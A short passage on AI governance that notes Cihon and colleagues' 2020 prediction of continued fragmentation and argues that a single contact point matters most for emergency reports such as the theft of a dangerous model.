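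Cihon and colleagues predicted in 2020 that AI governance would remain fragmented for now, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to coordinate. The prediction has held so far. Overlap is less of a problem for scientific panels, which can check each other's conclusions, and for standards, which can compete. But a developer that discovers the theft of a dangerous model should not have to work out which of five organisations to warn, so the case for a single contact point is strongest for emergency reports.
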